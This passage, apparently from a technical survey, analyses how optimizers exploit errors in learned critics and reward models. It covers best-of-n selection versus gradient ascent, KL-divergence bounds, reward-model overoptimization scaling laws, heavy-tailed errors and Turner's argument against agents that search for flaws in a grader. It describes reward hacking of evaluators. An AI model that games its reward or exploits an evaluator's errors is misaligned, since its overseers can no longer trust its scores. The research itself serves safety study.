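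Selection uses only the order of the critic's scores, so any strictly increasing function of the critic would lead to the same choice, as Lin and colleagues point out. Gradient ascent, however, needs accurate slopes. On the rippled critic, an actor that starts at a random action and takes very small steps stops at the nearest crest, so the true value of its action still averages about 0.67. Selecting from 16 random candidates gives an average of at least 0.97, because the ripple can make the selected action at most 0.02 worse than the best candidate.

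### How far selection moves from its source

Let $p(a)$ be the source's probability density and $F(a)$ the chance that a fresh draw from the source scores no higher than $a$. For a candidate at $a$ to win, the other $n-1$ must all score lower, and any of the $n$ candidates could be the winner. The winner's density is therefore

$$p_n(a) = n\,F(a)^{n-1}\,p(a).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this distribution has moved from the source. It is the average of $\log(p_n/p)$ over the winner's distribution:

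$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_n}\log F(a).$$

If ties never occur, $F(a)$ for a single draw is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The winner's $F(a)$ is the largest of $n$ such numbers and has density $nu^{n-1}$. The average of its logarithm is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\; du = -\frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

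When candidates can tie, this value is an upper bound on the divergence. If each candidate gets a random number to break ties, the joint distribution of the winner and its number has exactly this divergence, and discarding the number can only reduce it. For example, if the critic scores every action equally, selection leaves the action distribution unchanged and the divergence is zero.

The divergence grows slowly with $n$, from 0.64 at $n=4$ to 3.17 at $n=64$. But these figures are per decision, and they add up over an episode. Choosing between two candidates adds only 0.19 per decision, which comes to 19 over 100 decisions.

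The formula for $p_n$ also gives a more direct guarantee that selection multiplies the probability of any set of actions by at most $n$, because $F(a)$ is at most 1. The risk of choosing an overrated action therefore depends on how often the source proposes one, which the KL formula does not measure.

### Equal divergence, unequal exposure

In the one-state problem, no action is worth more than 1. Apart from negligible excesses elsewhere, the bumpy critic gives scores above 1 only to actions between about 0.746 and 0.841. If any candidate falls in that interval, selection picks an overrated action. The interval covers 4.8 per cent of the range, so the chance that at least one of $n$ uniformly distributed candidates falls in it is $1-(1-0.048)^n$. For the last column of the table, the candidates come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2.

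| Candidates | KL divergence | Chance of an overrated candidate, uniform source | Average true value, uniform source | Chance of an overrated candidate, normal source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.67 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 18% | 0.83 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 54% | 0.65 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 96% | 0.39 | 0.5% |

With the uniform source, a few extra candidates help because one is likely to be close to the best action. After that, more candidates mostly raise the chance of hitting the bump, and the average true value falls. With the normal source, the average true value rises from 0.96 for a single draw to about 0.997 at $n=64$. The divergence at $n=64$ is the same for both sources, but the risk of hitting the bump is nearly 200 times greater with the uniform one.

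Two policies can diverge equally from the same starting distribution and still differ in how often they exploit the critic's errors. Moving the normal distribution's mean from 0 to 0.504, without changing its spread, gives a KL divergence of 3.17, the same as choosing the best of 64 draws. A draw from the shifted distribution has about a 7 per cent chance of landing in the overrated interval, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best of 64. Using KL divergence to limit how much a policy changes therefore doesn't limit how much it exploits the critic.

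### Gradient ascent from the same starting points

An actor with a uniformly random start has a 17 per cent chance of ending on the bump, about the same as the risk for the best of four. The actor's true value averages 0.89, better than selection achieves at any $n$ in the table. If the start is drawn from the normal source, the chance is 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the risk for the best of 64. This is because gradient ascent is local, so more steps don't help it find a distant false peak, whereas selection eventually finds one if given more candidates. With more than about 8,000 candidates from the normal source, selection is more likely than not to pick an overrated action.

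The comparison reverses if the source produces no actions near the bump. If it draws uniformly between −0.7 and 0.7, every candidate scores at most 1, and selection never reaches the false peak, however large $n$ is. But an actor that starts above about 0.66, as about 3 per cent do, climbs out of the source's range to 0.796. With more action dimensions, the critic's slope can lead away from the data in more directions.

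Neither method is safer in every case. Choosing the best of $n$ is risky when $n$ is large and the source sometimes proposes overrated actions. Gradient ascent is risky when the critic's slope leads from ordinary actions to overrated ones.

### Weighted imitation and gradient-trained actors

Policy extraction is the step that turns a trained critic into a policy. Besides selection and gradient ascent, a common method is weighted imitation, which trains an actor to copy recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated advantage $A$. Its loss is

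$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big(e^{hA(s,a)}\,\big(-\log\pi(a|s)\big)\Big).$$

At $h=1$, an action with an advantage of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an average action. The actor never uses the critic's gradient, and the critic scores only recorded actions.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues compared extraction methods and found that actors trained on the critic's gradient, with a penalty for leaving the data, often did better than those trained by weighted imitation. This is plausible because following the gradient can lead to better actions than any recorded, while weighted imitation mainly chooses among the recorded ones.

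A fair comparison of extraction methods needs a critic that doesn't depend on the actor, such as the one trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL trains a state value $V(s)$ towards the upper end of the critic's estimates for recorded actions by giving estimates above $V$ more weight than those below it, commonly nine times as much. The critic's targets then use the next state's value, $V(s')$, so training never evaluates the critic on an action that the actor proposed. The critic can still be wrong about such actions, but those errors don't enter its targets directly.

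Choi and colleagues used IQL critics to compare gradient-trained actors with weighted imitation on nine locomotion datasets, with four runs per setting. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, the gradient-trained actor failed at a setting where weighted imitation still earned high returns. Expert data contain little variety, so the critic's gradients there probably depend heavily on extrapolation. The result doesn't show which method is better overall, because the same nominal setting need not move the two actors equally far from the data.

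Weighted imitation doesn't keep an actor inside the data either. In Lin and colleagues' measurement, described earlier, the weighted imitator left the reference region nearly twice as often as the gradient-trained actor. However, that result comes from one environment, and the researchers first projected the actions onto two dimensions, so departures in other directions would not show.

### One large step or several small ones

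The amount of gradient-based optimization can also vary while the method stays the same. Choi and colleagues replaced TD3+BC's single actor with a chain. The first actor stays near the recorded actions, each later actor stays near the one before it, and only the last one chooses the actions taken. They divided a total optimization budget $T$ equally among the actors, where $T$ sets the weight of the critic's score relative to the penalty for moving away.

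For budgets up to 1.5, the length of the chain made little difference. For budgets above 1.5 and up to 10, a chain of four actors scored 79.9 on average, while the single actor scored 41.9. Taking smaller steps may not explain the whole gap, because the length of the chain also changes how the critic learns. The first actor supplies the next actions for the critic's targets, and in a chain of four it receives only a quarter of the budget, so it stays closer to the data.

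In this range, the last actor scored 9.1 points higher than the first, so the first averaged about 71. The first actor alone therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the gain over TD3+BC. A control in which the later actors all stayed near the first actor, instead of near their predecessors, did slightly better on average. Most of the benefit seems to come from letting a cautious actor supply the targets, and a smaller part from further optimization afterwards.

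### Reranking a frozen imitation actor

Lin and colleagues took this separation further by not using the critic to train the actor at all. They trained an actor to imitate the data for a million updates, froze it, and then trained a critic for another million. At each decision, the agent sampled several actions from the actor and took the one with the highest critic score. They tested this on 30 goal-reaching tasks in six simulated environments, with five runs per task.

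With an IQL critic, an actor trained jointly with the critic had a mean success rate of 47.9 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for a frozen imitation actor whose proposals the critic reranked. Without reranking, the imitation actor succeeded about 14 per cent of the time. On a task with two cubes, choosing randomly among 32 of its proposals did no better than taking a single proposal, so the improvement came from the critic's ranking.

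Reranking also helps jointly trained actors, which makes the main comparison hard to interpret. The table gives success rates on a puzzle environment for different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Jointly trained actor with reranking | Frozen imitation actor with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 68.9% | 78.2% |
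| 32 | 66.2% | 76.4% |

Adding selection to the jointly trained actor raised its score by up to 40 points. The frozen actor's best result was only about 7 points higher than the jointly trained actor's, and both varied by similar amounts between runs. The jointly trained actor was also much better when there were few candidates. On this environment, most of the reported advantage therefore comes from selection, and the benefit of using an actor that was never trained to follow the critic is less certain.

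The researchers also chose $n$ separately for each task, apparently using the same runs whose results they reported. This favours reranking, because the jointly trained actor was not adjusted for each task in this way. With a separate $n$ for each puzzle task, the reported average was 84 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best single value in the table. The two averages cover different points in training, so the choice of $n$ may not explain the whole difference.

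The best $n$ was often small. On the two-cube task, success with the IQL critic rose from 5 per cent with one candidate to 69 per cent with two and 77 per cent with four, then fell to 62 per cent with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual candidates that the critic overrates, as in the one-state example. They didn't measure the true values of the chosen actions, so the critic might also have ranked ordinary candidates badly. For four of the 30 tasks, a single candidate worked best, so the IQL critic's ranking didn't help there.

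A jointly trained actor can still outperform reranking. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains its own critic and a gradient-based actor, reached 88 per cent in a large ant maze, where the best reranking method reached 49 per cent. It also led in a humanoid maze, by 69 to 61 per cent, but did far worse than reranking with an IQL critic in the other four environments. Because its critic differs too, these results don't isolate the effect of the extraction method. With a frozen actor, however, selection can't find a good action that the actor never proposes.

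### Using gradients while an action forms

Many recent imitation actors generate an action gradually. A flow-matching actor, for example, starts from random noise and follows a learned velocity $v$ until it reaches an action. The critic can influence this process before the action is finished. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with QGF (Q-guided flow), which leaves the actor's weights unchanged. Each generation step, at a time $t$ between 0 and 1, runs as follows.

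1. The actor's velocity gives a rough prediction of the finished action, $\hat a = a_t + (1-t)\,v$.
2. The critic's action-gradient at that prediction gives a direction $g$.
3. The unfinished action moves to $a_t + \delta\,(v + g/\beta)$, where $\delta$ is the step length and $\beta$ controls how weak the guidance is.

The prediction matters because the critic was trained only on finished actions. An earlier method took the critic's gradient at the unfinished action itself, which may be unlike anything in the data. Another option is to complete the action first and then take a few gradient steps from it.

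Zhou and colleagues compared these methods using the same kind of IQL critic on 20 tasks, with ten runs each. The methods chose five actions at a time, which made the search space larger. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Where the method uses the critic's gradient | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the finished action | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |
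| At the unfinished action | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Through the whole generation process | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| At the predicted action (QGF) | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |
| During training (best trained actor) | 74.3 | 13.8 | 38.2 | 78.1 | 51.1 |

Gradient steps from the finished action did worst. In every environment, tuning chose the smallest available step size, so larger steps probably hurt. This may be because nothing pulls the action back towards the data after generation ends, whereas the actor's velocity still influences it during generation. But the small steps may also have been too weak to improve the action much.

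The strongest evidence of exploitation comes from following the critic's gradient at the unfinished action. Zhou and colleagues found that this produced actions with higher critic estimates than any other method, including best-of-n selection. Those actions were also the farthest from recorded ones, and they led to lower success than QGF's actions did. All the methods used the same critic, so a better critic can't explain the higher estimates. QGF and best-of-n selection had similar critic estimates and similar performance.

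More guidance usually helped QGF at first, but too much lowered its success. Selecting from too many candidates has a similar effect, though the cause can differ. A larger $n$ increases the chance of selecting one of the source's rare actions, while stronger guidance can produce actions that the source would almost never generate.

### Steering a policy that keeps learning

*QPILOTS* (2026) presents a closely related method. Its simpler version also evaluates the critic at a predicted finished action, but rescales the gradient so that the size of the guidance is a fixed fraction of the actor's own step. A steep false slope therefore can't push the action arbitrarily far in one step, but it can still push it in the wrong direction. A second version samples several possible finished actions and combines their gradients, which requires training another network.

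On 50 simulated tasks with eight runs each, the second version succeeded 48 per cent of the time after training on fixed data and 90 per cent after further online training. The simpler version scored 44 and 89 per cent, so the extra network accounted for little of the performance. A best-of-32 method scored 34 and 49 per cent.

Extraction alone doesn't explain the gap between steering and selection. The best-of-32 method used a different critic, and the researchers took its scores from earlier work instead of rerunning it. Online training also updated the imitation actor as well as the critic. The actor kept learning from the replay buffer, which by then included the agent's own steered actions, so the actor could also move towards better actions.

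The researchers applied *QPILOTS* to a frozen copy of π0.5, a pretrained robot model with about three billion parameters, on six simulated manipulation tasks where the model initially succeeded between 5 and 50 per cent of the time. They trained only a critic online, with five runs per method. The simpler version of *QPILOTS* improved on the frozen model in all six tasks and did best in five. Best-of-5 selection with the same kind of critic levelled off well below that version.

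This comparison is closer to a test of extraction, but each agent still collected its own data. A better policy may collect more useful data, which improves its critic. The selection method also had only five candidates, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with a larger $n$. The critic's targets used the next action stored in the buffer to save computation, so the extraction method affected the critic only through the data it collected.

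### Hybrids and their cost

An agent can also combine gradients and selection by generating several guided actions and keeping the one the critic scores highest. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, QGF alone did better than the best of four unguided actions and about as well as the best of 16. QGF with four candidates also matched the best of 16.

Combining the two methods puts more optimization pressure on the critic. In the one-state problem, if each of four uniform candidates first climbs the critic's gradient, the chance of choosing an overrated action rises from 18 to 52 per cent. QGF's tuned settings are consistent with this concern, since the best guidance strength was 3 to 12.5 times lower with selection than without it. This suggests that the two forms of optimization partly replace each other.

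Zhou and colleagues say that selection needs orders of magnitude more computation than QGF. The difference appears smaller for the values of $n$ above, judging by the number of network evaluations. With ten generation steps and two critics, choosing the best of four candidates requires 40 actor evaluations and 8 critic evaluations. QGF requires 10 actor evaluations and 20 critic evaluations, with a backward pass after each critic evaluation. If the networks are the same size, the two methods require similar amounts of computation at four candidates, and selection requires about four times as much as QGF at 16.

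Running time can matter more than the amount of computation. Lin and colleagues generated all candidates in parallel, so choosing among 32 took 0.44 milliseconds, compared with 0.31 for one imitation action, even though computation rose about fortyfold. For a small actor, the extra computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer gradients. It is a stronger reason when the actor has billions of parameters and the critic is small.

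### How much the critic matters

Changing the critic can matter more than changing the extraction method. On the two-cube task, Lin and colleagues used the same imitation actor with two critics. With four candidates to choose from, the success rate was 77 per cent with the IQL critic and 26 per cent with a critic that builds long-range values by combining shorter journeys. The source and number of candidates were the same, so the difference comes from how the critics ranked them.

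When Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on half or a quarter of the data, QGF's performance fell on some tasks. When they instead trained the imitation actor on less data and left the critic unchanged, performance stayed about the same. Guidance can make up for a weaker actor by moving its actions, but it can't correct a wrong gradient. Selection would probably depend more on the actor, because it can only choose among the actions the actor proposes.

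Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, held extraction fixed and changed how the critic learns. They used four kinds of policy: an ordinary actor with a normal distribution, best-of-n selection from an imitation actor, an actor that compresses flow generation into one step, and one that outputs several actions at a time. Their critic keeps the usual one-step target but adds a check over longer stretches of recorded experience. For true optimal values,

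$$Q^{\star}(s_i,a^{\star}_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big(G_{i:j} + \gamma^{\,j-i}\,Q^{\star}(s_j,a_j)\big),$$

where $a^{\star}_i$ is the best action at time $i$ and $G_{i:j}$ is the discounted reward between times $i$ and $j$. Acting well from the start can't be worse than following recorded actions first. If a later estimate is high enough to break this rule, the extra loss lowers it. A matching penalty raises earlier estimates that are too low.

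The new critic improved average success with all four kinds of policy, even though the main comparison gave each critic the same number of evaluations per update. The largest difference was in a giant humanoid maze, where the agents used best-of-n selection. Agents with the new critic succeeded 75.7 per cent of the time, those whose targets summed several recorded rewards before bootstrapping succeeded at most 38.4 per cent of the time, and those with ordinary one-step targets never succeeded.

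Every reward in this maze is −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive. Yet in 14 of 15 runs with one-step targets, the critic's average estimate rose above zero, and estimates grew to more than 900 in magnitude. Drawing candidates from an imitation actor did not prevent this, because the critic's targets still used the policy's chosen action as the next action, which left the feedback loop in place. An IQL critic avoids that loop, whether the agent later selects among candidates or follows gradients.

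## Other learned evaluators that are optimized against

A critic is one kind of learned proxy, a trained model whose score stands in for a quantity that is harder to measure. A learned proxy is trained on examples from one distribution, but an optimizer searching for high scores may find inputs far from those examples. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a learned helper model if the helper directly supplies the system's training signal, and less likely if the system's training goal is largely independent of the helper's output.

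The table compares critics with four other learned proxies.

| Learned proxy | Training data | Optimizer | Source of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Recorded transitions and its own estimates | An actor, or a search over actions | Returns from new experience |
| Reward model for text | People's choices between responses | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection | New human judgements |
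| Reward model for images | People's choices between images | Gradient ascent on the generator's weights | New human judgements |
| Design model | Designs with measured scores | A search over designs | Measurements of new designs |
| Dynamics model | Recorded transitions | A planner | Observed results of actions |

### Image generators

Tuning an image generator with a learned reward is the closest parallel to DDPG. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps to produce an image. A second network, trained on people's preferences, scores the finished image. Because pixels are continuous, the gradient of the score can pass back through the image and the denoising steps into the generator's weights, just as the critic's gradient passes through the action into the actor's weights. As with DDPG's critic, accurate scores don't guarantee an accurate gradient.

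As in attacks on image classifiers, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a learned evaluator's score. Because an image generator shares its weights across prompts, it may also learn a style that raises the score on all of them and makes its images less varied. Developers can limit these problems by stopping early, training only a small set of weights, or penalizing departures from the original generator. They need people to judge the new images to find out whether higher scores still mean better images.

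### Offline design

Offline design tries to find a better molecule, protein or machine part using only a fixed set of earlier designs and their measured scores. A network $f(x)$ learns to predict the score of a design $x$, and a search follows its gradient to a new design. Training doesn't use bootstrapping, so errors can't feed back into the training targets, but the search can still end at a false maximum between the recorded designs.

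Conservative objective models lower such peaks before the final search. During training, the method takes gradient steps on $f$ from recorded designs $x$ to reach new designs $x'$, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}f(x') - \mathbb{E}f(x)\big),$$

where $y$ is the measured score. The second term works like the penalty in conservative Q-learning, with gradient ascent in place of the actor. It lowers false peaks, but also the predictions for designs that really are better than any recorded one.

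### Learned dynamics models

A planner can use a learned dynamics model to compare many action sequences and pick the one with the highest predicted return. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot gains speed by pushing its foot into the floor, the planner will favour sequences in which the robot does this.

Longer plans let more errors accumulate. Suppose 1,000 candidate sequences all have a true return of 0, and each predicted step adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total error has a standard deviation of 0.5 after 25 steps and 1 after 100. A planner that picks the sequence with the highest predicted return will overestimate its return by about 1.6 on average for 25-step plans and 3.2 for 100-step plans. Planners can reduce the problem by looking only a short way ahead, penalizing sequences on which several models disagree, or replanning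 after every action, which replaces the predicted state with the observed one.

A dynamics model can also help correct a critic, as in experiments by Voelcker and colleagues, but only if the model is accurate for the actions the actor chooses. Otherwise, the actor may exploit the model's errors instead.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

The most detailed measurements of how a learned proxy fails under optimization come from studies of reward models for language models. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then either train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection.

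Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of responses changes as optimization continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of the pairs. They then optimized responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

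Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold score, relative to the initial policy's average, followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning respectively. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the loss that eventually outweighs it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

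With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, or about 147 candidates. The gain at that point is one standard deviation of the gold score. With about 24 million candidates, the gain would fall to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

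Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data didn't improve it. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar.

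Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to produce the same gain or the same damage. As in the one-state problem, the same divergence could come with different amounts of exploitation. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

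### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent error, and the reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. As the optimizer raises the proxy, the true reward then keeps rising too, on average by half as much.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. A critic makes a similar error when it extrapolates a slope beyond the recorded actions.

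The formulas describe how two reward models disagree, which may differ from how a reward model and people disagree. The gold and proxy models were both based on GPT-3, so they may share errors that people would notice. The study also doesn't cover cases where the gold standard differs from what people want, such as when labellers choose answers that only look good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than the reference answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n selection, fitted about as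 well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls, but not that the formula needs a logarithm.

### How much optimization the data support

More comparisons should allow more optimization, but Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain over the initial policy satisfies

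$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information, because it can't concentrate enough on high rewards. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can't expect to do better than the best of the relevant ones. The highest of $N$ normal draws grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

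Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$.

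A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so this proxy's results don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. Returns diminish quickly under either form. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only about 40 per cent.

The researchers increased the number of comparisons, $M$, by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts instead of the number of comparisons. They also didn't train a policy. Their alternative to best-of-n selection reweighted the same sampled responses, so the results don't show what happens when reinforcement learning produces responses that the initial model would hardly ever generate.

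Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$, because a larger divergence risks overoptimization. Their theory supports the limit on useful optimization better than the risk of decline. To show that the predicted gain is achievable, they construct a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Raising the average score of such a proxy raises the average true reward by the same amount, so too large a $K$ could waste effort but wouldn't make the policy worse. The decline in real systems must come from systematic errors in the proxies.

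### Best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies how well one can choose responses with an imperfect reward model. Its guarantees depend on coverage, which measures how likely the initial model is to sample the responses a good policy would give.

A short calculation shows why coverage matters. Let $p$ be the initial distribution, $p_n$ the distribution of the best of $n$, and $\epsilon$ the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples from $p$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on selected responses satisfies

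$$\mathbb{E}_{p_n}|e| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big((p_n/p)^2\big)} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}}\;\epsilon .$$

For large $n$, the multiplier is about $\sqrt{n/2}$. The bumpy critic has a root-mean-square error of about 0.21 over the whole action range. Choosing the best of 4 uniform candidates gives a bound of 0.32, and choosing the best of 64 gives a bound of 1.2, which is higher than the bump.

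The quantity under the square root is one plus the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy concentrates on rare responses. For best-of-64 sampling, the chi-squared divergence is about 31 and the KL divergence is 3.17. The paper's algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, is closely related to a training method that penalizes chi-squared divergence to reduce overoptimization.

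*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against measuring a reward model's quality by squared error, because squared error depends on the scale of the scores and selection doesn't. The paper proves that best-of-n selection is optimal under a measure of error that it argues is more appropriate. The disagreement is therefore largely about which assumptions one can make about the reward model. The paper also proposes a modified version of best-of-n selection to reduce overoptimization.

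*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model ranking every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. Policy-gradient training depends on the differences between scores as well as their order. If a model gives the worse of two responses 0.50 and the better one 0.51, selection always picks the better one, but the policy gradient is 50 times smaller than if the scores were 0.50 and 1.00. An actor also gets a small gradient when its critic is accurate but gives different actions nearly equal values.

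Researchers often try to correct reward models by estimating the models' uncertainty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles, which compare several reward models, as a common way to do this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes ensembles as impractical because organizations usually train only one reward model per domain. Its alternative uses a single, unchanged reward model and makes best-of-n selection more pessimistic by drawing on methods that encourage agents to explore.

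### Heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL divergence protects against exploitation only if very large errors are rare enough. Suppose a reward model's error is independent of quality and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Then one in a trillion of the initial model's responses has an error above a million. If a policy gives these responses a total probability of 0.001 and otherwise copies the initial model, it raises the average score by about 2,000 without changing the average quality, at a KL divergence of only 0.02. If the error were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 2,000 through error alone would require a KL divergence of at least 2 million.

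*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the initial model. When it is light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. Kwa et al. searched for high-scoring inputs to real reward models and found that the tails looked light, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

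Light tails rule out this failure but not every decline in quality. If the error is related to quality, as when a model overrates long answers, more optimization can still make responses worse. Layer normalization in a critic has a similar limitation.

### Where the comparison with critics breaks down

A reward model usually stays fixed while a policy trains on it, whereas a critic learns from its own predictions at the actor's actions. A fixed reward model's errors therefore can't grow through bootstrapping, the way the critic's did in the looping problem, but they can't shrink either. An online critic may lower its estimate of an overrated action once the agent tries it, while a fixed reward model will keep giving an overrated response the same high score.

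Developers can retrain the reward model on the new policy's responses. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$, that the distances add up, and that $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ stay the same. The final gold score is then $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ higher than after a single round. They didn't test these assumptions, and the formula can't hold for arbitrarily large $k$.

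Correcting a reward model usually takes more work than correcting a critic. A simulated robot can try an action that the critic overrates and record the reward within a fraction of a second. Judging a long answer may take a person several minutes, and the person may make the same mistake as the reward model. The difference is smaller for critics trained offline, where the policy can't try new actions, and for critics trained on a learned reward, where trying actions can expose the critic's errors but not the reward model's.

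The optimizers also differ, because text consists of discrete tokens and can't be shifted slightly along the reward model's gradient. Reinforcement learning usually samples whole responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so only errors in the reward model's scores, not in its gradient, affect the policy directly. This is similar to best-of-n selection, except that each update also changes the policy that generates later samples, so the policy can move far from where it started.

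### Turner's argument against optimizing a grader

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that no one should build an agent whose goal is to get high scores from an evaluator. They consider an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them, for instance by predicting how many diamonds each plan would produce.

1. The designer wants diamonds, but the actor's goal is to find plans that the grader rates as highly as possible.
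2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and people won't be able to build a grader that is accurate on all of them. Some plans will get high grades for reasons that have nothing to do with diamonds.
3. Choosing the highest-graded of many plans favours those whose grades are too high, and the effect grows with the number of plans. This is known as the optimizer's curse.
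4. A capable enough actor will therefore find plans that get high grades by error, and prefer them to plans that produce diamonds.
5. A better grader doesn't remove the actor's reason to look for errors. Designers should instead aim for an agent that values diamonds themselves.

An example with two children illustrates the last step. One wants to work hard, while the other wants plans that his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds flaws in his mother's judgement and exploits them.

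The third premise is the upward bias of a noisy maximum, which is well established. The second is less certain. A grader, like a critic that is maximized exactly, could be imperfect and still safe to optimize if its errors were small for every plan. Turner and Baker are confident that no one will build such a grader for an open-ended world, but they don't prove it. The experiments on reward models show large errors under optimization, but also real gains before performance declined. They don't test a policy that deliberately looks for flaws, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so.

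In the comments, Turner explained that he was criticizing what a trained agent is trying to do, and that using an evaluative model to provide gradients to an actor didn't seem doomed to him. His argument therefore isn't directly about DDPG or TD3, whose actors may have learned to choose overrated actions but don't search for high scores when they act. Direct maximization is closer to what he describes because it does search for high scores at that point.

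### Can a capable planner avoid searching over evaluations?

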